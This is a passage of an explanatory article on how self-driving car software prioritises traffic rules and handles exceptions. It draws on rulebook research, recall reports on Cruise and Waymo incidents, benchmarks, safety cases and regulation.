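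How a rule measures a breach affects what the car does once it has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 for staying below 45 km/h and 1 for exceeding it, a car that has to speed up for a moment can't lower its score by slowing down again. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps it lower. Similarly, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can't avoid hitting someone.

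*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives examples of the three ways two rules can relate. One rule can outrank the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. They can tie, like staying on the drivable area and respecting lane direction. Or they may not be comparable, like protecting property and protecting animals. Mathematicians call this kind of order a preorder, which is a partial order that also allows ties.

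Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more seriously than y, there is a higher-ranking rule that x breaks less seriously. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four ways of dealing with an obstacle:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
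| c | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose getting past the obstacle ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and not comparable to each other. Then a is the worst trajectory because it is blocked, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c aren't comparable, so the developer may use either. The best trajectory becomes b if the developer ranks lane keeping above clearance, or c if clearance ranks higher.

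This lets several parties write one rulebook together. Konstantin Slutsky explains in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* (2026) that a law could put avoiding harm to people and property at the top and let manufacturers rank staying in lane against staying away from the kerb. Manufacturers may add priorities as long as they don't contradict the law's.

In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups would cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including those for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals.

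### Priority orders and weighted penalties

The usual alternative is to add up weighted penalties. Suppose crossing a double solid line adds a penalty of 50 points and each second of delay adds 1. A car stuck behind a slow tractor will stay in lane if overtaking would only save 30 seconds. But if overtaking also gives a smoother ride worth 15 points and saves fuel worth 10, the total gain is 55 points and the car crosses the line. With a penalty of 500, the car would still cross if the small gains added up to more than 500.

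If a priority order ranks the line above time, comfort and fuel, no saving in those can justify crossing it. Developers can imitate such an order with weights, but the weights have to be very unequal. Suppose plan A breaks the higher rule by 0.01 more than plan B, and plan B breaks the lower rule by 50 more than plan A. The weighted sum favours plan B only if the higher rule's weight is more than 5,000 times the lower rule's. If plan A breaks the higher rule by only 0.001 more, the weight has to be more than 50,000 times as large. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a parameter k that, as it grows, shrinks the lower rules' relative weights until they can't affect the comparison. Some k is large enough for any given pair of plans, but it may be too small for another pair.

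Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who worked on the 2019 paper and is now at Iowa State, also objects that a single total doesn't show why the car made its choice. She told the university that safety should be a limit the system never crosses, but that dividing goals into hard and soft constraints gives no guidance when the car can't satisfy a hard one. Under a priority order, lesser goals can't justify a breach, and the car can still compare breaches when it can't avoid them all.

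However, a strict ranking of rules can make a car far too timid, just as a very high crash penalty can. If avoiding collisions ranks highest, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in collision risk outweighs any delay.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The Iowa State researchers' work in 2026 partly addresses this. A paper that Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli published in February showed how to generate plans that follow a priority order. In March, Wongpiromsarn gave each rule a way of measuring risk, ρ, and an acceptable level, γ. The planner then compares only the excess:

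excess risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

All plans at or below the acceptable level tie on that rule, so lower-ranking rules can decide between them.

In her example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Someone may step into the road by accident, but pedestrians are also more likely to cross if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact. The probabilities are assumptions chosen for the example:

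| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Score if someone does | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed in lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down at 1 m/s² | 1.0% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s² | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed and move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Braking gently has an average collision score nearly eight times that of holding speed. The best plan depends on the limits. If a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should hold its speed in lane, which breaks no other rule. If that risk is too high but leaving the lane by a metre is acceptable, the car should move sideways. If neither is acceptable, it should brake to a stop. Braking gently can be the best plan if only the worst case counts and a score of 175 is acceptable but 225 is not.

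Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best for everyone. The sideways plan also depends on an empty lane. An incident in Romania inspired the example. A Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid someone who had fallen into the road.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), published in September, adds a way to search for the best policy. The algorithm works through the rules in order of priority, divides the possible policies into groups, tests one policy from each group and discards groups that can't contain the best one. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.2, the tested policy has a risk of 0.7, and risks within its group differ by at most 0.3. Every policy in the group then has a risk of at least 0.4, so the algorithm can discard the group if it has already found a policy with a risk of 0.2 or less.

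The algorithm can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one. That guarantee requires a known limit on how quickly risk changes from one policy to the next. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated motorway merge. On a real road, the limit would be hard to establish because merging slightly later can turn a near miss into a crash.

### Learning within a fixed order

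Censi and colleagues suggest that developers can learn some of the numbers in a rulebook from data while keeping the order of the rules fixed. One such number is the minimum clearance from an obstacle, since drivers in different cities leave different amounts of room. They say a car can adapt this way without ever compromising safety, even if someone has tampered with the data, because the safety rules stay at the top of the order.

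That is true only if the top rules cover everything that matters for safety. If the car learns from its data to pass cyclists at 30 centimetres, a rule that counts only collisions won't be broken until a cyclist wobbles into the car. The top rule needs its own fixed minimum clearance, which the learned behaviour can then increase.

Developers can also train a planner to recognise when an exception applies. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses the German rule against crossing a solid line, which has an exception when the lane is blocked. The researchers built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an object blocking the car's lane somewhere along an 80-metre route.

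The planner earned 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the correct lane and lost points for colliding, leaving its lane or leaving the road. When the car approached an obstacle, the software cut the lane and road penalties to a tenth and left the collision penalty unchanged. If the normal penalty is 1 point per metre, driving 20 metres in the opposite lane loses the planner 20 points on a clear road but only 2 near an obstacle.

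A planner that chose whole trajectories learned to go round the obstacle in most scenarios, and did better with the reduced penalties than without them. When it failed, it was usually because it returned to its lane too early. The reduced penalties made no clear difference for a planner that output steering and acceleration directly.

The reward that Bogdoll and colleagues call a rulebook is a weighted sum, so enough progress could still outweigh a collision. The software also received an exact signal from the simulator when an obstacle was near. A real car would have to detect whether the vehicle ahead was parked or waiting at a light, and if it wrongly classified a waiting vehicle as parked, it would move into the opposite lane to overtake a queue.

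### When obeying the law is more dangerous

Traffic law already allows some exceptions. In Britain, for example, a driver who mounts the pavement has a defence if they did so to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. A self-driving car would have to decide whether it was in such an emergency. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) argues that strict compliance doesn't always minimise harm, and that human drivers rely on discretion that is hard to program.

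They examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents. Most of those who answered would let a self-driving car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to avoid doing so. Only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Opponents worried about children and disabled people who couldn't get out of the way, and about a car losing control when it hit the kerb at speed.

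Opinions on speeding were also divided. Supporters of exceptions gave the example of finishing an overtaking manoeuvre before oncoming traffic arrived, and proposed allowing speeding for at most five or ten seconds. Opponents replied that a car that needs to speed to finish overtaking shouldn't have started, and that any tolerance would become the new speed limit. They also saw no need to give a computer the leeway that police give drivers for inattention or an inaccurate speedometer.

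The opponents are right about most planned overtaking, but their argument doesn't cover a car that began overtaking safely and then met an unexpected vehicle. The car then has to weigh braking and pulling back in against briefly going faster.

Reed and colleagues want legislators to define an "ethical goal function", a formula for how good or bad each outcome is, so that manufacturers don't have to decide this. The car would then choose the action with the highest value. This would make the choice democratic, but a single formula could bring back the problem of weighted penalties unless it ranked avoiding some harms above any amount of convenience.

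### How a pull-over rule dragged a pedestrian

A written rule can itself cause extreme behaviour. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

According to findings Cruise published from Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

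Pulling over after a minor side impact is normally sensible because it clears the road. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. He combined the timelines in the investigation reports and found that the car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h), then stopped because the trapped pedestrian's resistance made a wheel spin, which the software detected as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

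A higher-ranking rule against moving with a person under the car wouldn't have been enough, because the software hadn't detected her there. The rule would need a condition the software could detect, such as having just hit something after losing track of a nearby pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for approval from remote staff. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

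The same crash is also an argument for stricter rules. Earlier, the pedestrian had taken 2.6 seconds to walk across the robotaxi's lane in a crosswalk, while the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary action for people in a crosswalk. With a fixed rule to slow down, the car would probably have reached the scene later and at a lower speed.

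The evidence comes largely from investigations that Cruise paid for. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response to the crash, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients (Smith, 2024). The firm didn't find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, but FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* (2026) reports that Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The technical account is more reliable than the company's word alone, because it includes second-by-second data and findings that embarrassed Cruise. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023.

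### Emergency responders

Stopping can also be the wrong response at the scene of a fire. By August 2023, Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, had documented 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses, according to FreightWaves. She described cars that stopped in front of fire stations, drove over hoses and froze at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. A car that stops because its software can't interpret the scene may be following all its rules and still block a fire engine.

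The problem has continued. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog.

Some of these conflicts can be resolved just by ranking the rules. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the officer's direction should outrank the light. Recognizing the officer and the gesture is harder. The software should not follow directions from everyone in a reflective jacket, because that would make the car easy to misdirect, but requiring certainty could keep the car at the light while an ambulance waits behind it.

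Streetsblog proposes requiring manufacturers to show what a vehicle does in each predictable exception and who can override it. Remote operators would have defined powers, and the company would log how they used them. This could resolve many blockages, but a remote operator also needs to know what is happening around the car, and at a fire the firefighters have the best view.

### Should a car be allowed to break rules?

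The main argument for fixed rules is that the same software that makes mistakes would also decide when to make an exception. Suppose a car has good reason to cross a solid line once every 10,000 kilometres and always recognises it, but also wrongly detects such a reason once every 5,000 kilometres. Two out of three crossings will then be mistakes. The exception improves safety only if it prevents more harm than the mistaken crossings cause.

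Fixed rules also make a car more predictable, but not always. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a motorway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, so either obeying the limit or keeping up with traffic may increase the risk of a crash.

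The case for exceptions is strongest when every available plan breaks a rule. It is also strong when the law already provides an exception, as with a blocked lane. It is much weaker when the only benefit is saving time. Tesla's rolling stop, for example, was illegal despite its written conditions.

It is probably best to write the exceptions in advance, with conditions the software can check and an order of priority that public authorities have approved. The learned planner could then decide how to carry out an exception, such as when to pull out around a parked van and how much room to leave, but it could not invent new ones. After a crash, investigators could compare the car's records with the approved order to see whether the car had followed it, whether the car had misread the scene, and whether the order itself was wrong.

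## Where the boundary fails, and how it is tested

A car can enforce every approved rule, in the approved order, and still drive dangerously. Its software may misread the scene and so fail to apply the right rule. It may meet a scene that no rule covers, or other road users may not behave as a rule assumes. A safety filter that works well can hide a serious fault in the learned planner until the filter misses something. One incident can involve several of these failures, and the public record often doesn't show which occurred.

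### A correct rule in a misread scene

Suppose a car's software mistakes a red light for green once in every 100,000 red lights. A fleet that meets a million red lights will run about ten of them, however strict its rule against doing so.

A car can also recognise an instruction correctly and then stop following it. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes a crash in May 2026 at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. A Waymo robotaxi recognised the officer's signal to stop and waited at the line, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the robotaxi drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

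In temporal logic, the rule it needed looks much like the one for a stop sign:

G(h → (¬e W r))

Here h means that the officer signals stop, e that the car enters the junction, and r that the officer signals go. The order to stop stays in force until the officer signals go. If the software only checks whether it can currently see a stop signal, a passing lorry that blocks its view of the officer is enough to let the car enter the junction.

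Waymo found that its system did not fully retain the instruction while the officer was out of sight. That finding doesn't show whether the fault lay in a written rule or a learned component. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A car that does retain the instruction could wait indefinitely if it misses the signal to go, so it needs some other way to be released, such as a remote operator.

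### Water and road works

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads.

Perception seems to have worked here, since the car had detected a reason to stop. But Waymo's filing doesn't explain why the car kept going. A written rule or the learned planner may have made it slow down instead of stopping, or the software may have had no limit on driving into deep water.

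The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report. A ban on roads that may flood is also a fixed rule. The car doesn't have to judge the depth of the water, but the ban closes a whole road to avoid one stretch, and it doesn't help if the flood is somewhere nobody expected.

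Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned road works. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes those seven events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

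A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone needs better detection, while one that recognises the zone but ranks another hazard above it needs different priorities. Waymo doesn't state whether engineers wrote those priorities or a network learned them. The remedy covered both possible faults and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. That rule is sensible because a car can obey it before it is certain.

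Tiền Phong reports that Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes in eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November, after Waymo had added restrictions. There were no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways that month, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States while it worked on another fix.

### False assumptions about other road users

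The RSS following distance assumes that the car ahead can't stop faster than its brakes allow. With the first set of numbers used earlier, a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps a gap of about 40 metres. Suppose the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. In the worst case the formula allows for, the car behind has about 30 metres left when it starts to brake. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the minimum the rule requires, it hits the wreck at about 51 km/h. If it brakes at 8, it stops with about 2.6 metres to spare. The rule's assumption is false in both cases, and the car avoids a second crash only by braking harder than the rule requires.

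In Waymo's school-bus recall, a wrong prediction triggered a reasonable rule at the wrong time. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Its August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

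The rule against obstructing priority vehicles predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo doesn't state whether the rule, the prediction method or both were learned. Either way, ranking the rules could have limited the error's effect. If staying stopped for a school bus ranks above keeping out of the way, a car that wrongly classifies itself as an obstruction will still wait. Waymo made essentially this change to fix the problem.

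In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report that another car had approached from a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault, while the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passings, according to Michigan Public (2025).

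Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

On 12 January 2026, one of its cars passed another loading school bus in Austin. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

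The remote assistant made the decisive mistake, but the car's design allowed it to move on the assistant's answer. Engineers could require the car to stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. The NTSB's account doesn't show what the car's software had detected or with what confidence, so we can't tell whether that rule would have kept the car stopped on 12 January.

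In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's 2025 fix had failed. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after the company believed it had installed the fix.

### A safe stop that hid a planned collision

A car can also behave correctly while its learned planner makes a dangerous mistake. Researchers from Motional and MIT demonstrated this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Nature, 2026). They were testing the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which shows people what a planner is responding to.

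A learned planner turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene and then chooses a trajectory. The researchers inserted CW-Net between these two steps. It converts the summary into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and the final step has to use those concepts to choose the trajectory. The displayed concepts help determine what the planner does, whereas an explanation generated afterwards by other software could sound plausible and be wrong. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples.

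In tests on a private track, a Motional robotaxi stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net showed that the planner wasn't properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency braking took over at close range.

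Momchil Tomov of Motional, one of the paper's senior researchers, explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the car as a whole detected the cyclist, but the planner wasn't basing its decisions on that detection. A separate safety backup did the braking. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist after learning this.

In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, even after the researchers took the cone away. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. Without the display, engineers might have spent weeks improving how the car handled cones.

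Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so we can't infer from these cases how often a commercial planner makes such mistakes. CW-Net is also limited to reporting the concepts in its list. But the cyclist case shows that repeated safe stops are poor evidence of a safe planner when a backup is active.

### What a record of interventions can reveal

Developers can find masked faults by recording every time the filter overrules the planner. Suppose two versions of a planner have the same crash rate:

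| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner proposes a collision | Once per 1,000 km | Once per 100 km |
| Share the filter stops | 99% | 99.9% |
| Collisions | One per 100,000 km | One per 100,000 km |
| Collisions if fog cuts the filter's share to 90% | One per 10,000 km | One per 1,000 km |

In clear weather, the crash records of these versions are indistinguishable, but the intervention record shows that the filter overrules version B about ten times as often. Version B depends much more on the filter, so it becomes far more dangerous when the filter gets worse.

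Intervention rates can also expose a fault in a new release. If a fleet normally has 20 interventions per 10,000 kilometres and has 35 in the first 10,000 kilometres with new software, the increase is probably not due to chance. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in a similar way, by analysing an increase in how often its cars passed buses. They were counting violations, but counting rejected plans could reveal a fault before a car breaks a rule.

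The total number of interventions does not show how serious they were, so the developer should also record, for each one, the rejected plan, the limit it broke, the objects the software had detected and the action the car took instead. Engineers can then simulate what would have happened if the car had followed the plan. A group of rejected plans that all lead into cyclists points to one serious fault, while the same number that exceed a jerk limit by 1 per cent may hardly matter. SafetyNet's developers discovered in this way that their network underestimated the size of buses.

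A low intervention rate can be misleading because a filter doesn't intervene against dangers it fails to detect, so engineers also need evidence from outside the filter, such as reviewed recordings and police citations. Easier roads and looser limits lower the rate too, so comparisons make sense only on similar roads with the same filter settings.

California's disengagement figures don't fill this gap, because they needn't include a stop like the one for the cyclist.

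### What a formal proof assumes

A formal proof can show that a rule layer prevents a certain kind of crash in every situation its mathematical model describes, including situations nobody has tested. Take the filter described earlier that accepts a new plan only if the car can still stop safely after following it until the next check. The proof has two steps:

1. The car starts with a stopping manoeuvre that the filter has checked.
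2. At each check, the car either accepts a new plan that ends with another safe stop or carries out the stop it already has.

If the car has a safe stop at one check, it will have one at every later check of the journey. This holds whatever the learned planner proposes, so engineers can prove it about the filter without understanding the network.

The safety proof assumes that the brakes deliver the expected deceleration, that the software finishes each check on time and that the space needed for the stop stays clear. Engineers can allow for limited errors, for example by adding half a metre to the margin if the measured distance may be wrong by that much, but such a margin doesn't protect against a lorry that the car fails to detect.

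The theorem also covers only the property its writers chose, and even a parked car would satisfy this one. A proof about a formula doesn't guarantee that programmers implemented the formula correctly, so they also have to verify or test the code.

### A benchmark for traffic signs

Closed-loop benchmarks let researchers count violations over many simulated drives. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) includes automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and places the signs on fragments of real Moscow street maps. Its scenarios are designed so that a car can't comply by luck. At a no-entry sign, for example, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination. At a junction where the car must yield, a line of vehicles sets off along the main road just as the car arrives.

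The benchmark has 29 types of scenario. Each type uses 100 maps, with ten variations per map in traffic, speed and other conditions, for a total of 29,000 scenarios. Of these, 5,800 are for testing. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so it can't score well by standing still.

Smirnova and colleagues tested four basic types of planner on their own and then with written limits, such as hard braking before a stop line. The limited versions received the rule for each sign directly.

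| Planner | Success alone | Success with written limits | Collisions alone | Collisions with written limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a car-following formula | 7.2% | 76.9% | 21.0% | 15.9% |
| PPO, reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 77.4% | 27.5% | 16.9% |
| CaRL, reinforcement learning | 2.9% | 80.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| PlanT-2, imitation learning | 5.9% | 67.3% | 43.3% | 28.5% |

The written limits greatly improved the planners' scores without any change to the learned networks. But the planners on their own had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores partly reflect missing information. The comparison shows what written limits can add when a planner has never learned the signs.

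The researchers also retrained PlanT-2 on successful drives by the planners with written limits. Its success rate rose from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent, and its collision rate fell to 12.0 per cent. It still broke the target rule in 198 of the 5,800 tests, or 3.4 per cent. In another 1,430, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. Even the planners with written limits complied with the signs in only 94.3 to 98.4 per cent of tests.

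To test whether the retrained planner was using the signs, Smirnova and colleagues hid the signs' meaning in 580 tests and left the physical signs in place as plain obstacles. Success fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent. Before they hid the meaning, the planner's sign compliance in these tests was 90.3 per cent, lower than the 96.6 per cent in the full set, and they don't explain the difference. The exact compliance rate is therefore less certain than the effect of hiding the signs' meaning.

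Ordinary benchmark scores were a poor guide to success with signs. Across nine planners, the usual driving score had a rank correlation of −0.20 with success with signs. The collision rate was a much better guide, with a correlation of −0.93, though five of the nine planners were versions of the same car-following formula.

TrafficSignBench gives planners the signs as data, so it doesn't test whether software can recognize them in camera images. Most scenarios also focus on a single rule. A planner with a perfect score could still illegally pass a school bus if it misidentified the flashing lights or gave another rule priority.

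### Scenario tests and safety cases

A scenario test puts the car in a defined situation on a track or in simulation and checks whether it meets a pass mark. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains an unusually precise pass mark for a slower vehicle that cuts in. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the vehicle enters its lane, is greater than

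v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds allows for delay. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The requirement also assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

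Developers can't run every version of such a test on a track. Ten values for each of five quantities, such as the two speeds and the road's grip, give 100,000 combinations, so developers do most of this work in simulation.

Engineers should also introduce faults deliberately. They can send the filter a plan that goes straight through a cyclist, which tests the filter even if the planner rarely makes that mistake. They can delete the cyclist from the camera software's output to see whether lidar or radar still triggers the brakes. Switching off the emergency brake in simulation would have directly exposed the fault in Motional's experimental planner.

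A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim, such as "this car runs no more than one red light in 10 million". Suppose tests suggest that the planner proposes to run one red light in 10,000 and that the filter misses one such proposal in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one in 10 million.

That calculation works only if the two failures are independent. If a tenth of the planner's bad proposals come from misreading the light, and the filter relies on the same reading, the filter will miss all of them. The car then runs at least one red light in 100,000, a hundred times the claimed rate. A reviewer of the safety case should ask which sensors, networks and maps the planner and filter share.

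A software update can also invalidate the argument, as the change behind Waymo's school-bus violations illustrates.

### Crash rates cannot isolate the rules

The best independent evidence about Waymo's overall record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

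The researchers had to make the two sets of crashes comparable, because companies report minor scrapes that human drivers usually don't. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes on public roads with automation engaged, only 22 per cent met this standard. They included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

Even if every judgement was right, there were so few crashes that the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 59 and 75 per cent. The results also varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The method may understate Waymo's advantage, because many human drivers don't report crashes that they should.

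*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which is evidence against the idea that cautious automated cars always attract rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

Like Waymo's own crash figures, these results cover the whole service, from sensors to remote assistants, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule layer. To do that, researchers would have to compare the same planner with and without the rules. Smirnova and colleagues did this in simulation, but nobody could responsibly do it with driverless cars on public roads.

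A crash rate also leaves out violations that end without a crash, including every illegal school-bus passing in Waymo's 2025 recall. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the software release that led to those violations and before the freeway events of 2026.

### What regulators require

No US federal standard sets numerical limits on how an automated car drives, although NHTSA has begun gathering data for one. The agency mostly acts after a fault appears. Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones show that a pattern of dangerous driving can count as a safety defect even without a crash.

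Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only company that voluntarily provides its driverless mileage. The rules don't cover filter interventions either, so a safe stop like the one for the cyclist would go unreported. States can impose their own limits, as California did with its freeway ban. A California law also lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

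UN Regulation 157 combines fixed numbers with broader requirements. The draft regulation on automated driving systems, which a working group of the UN forum for vehicle rules approved in January 2026, relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, audits and monitoring on the road. This suits vehicles on city streets, where a short list of distances would not be enough, but the developer has to choose and defend many of the limits.

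The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires them to obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in. Approval depends on the manufacturer's documentation as well as tests. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would require driver-assistance systems to pass a set of tests before sale.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to travel "legally", which it defines as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is closer to a cap on the average number of violations than to a hard constraint. The government's statement of safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, so a developer will have to show how often its car breaks the law and how serious those breaches are.
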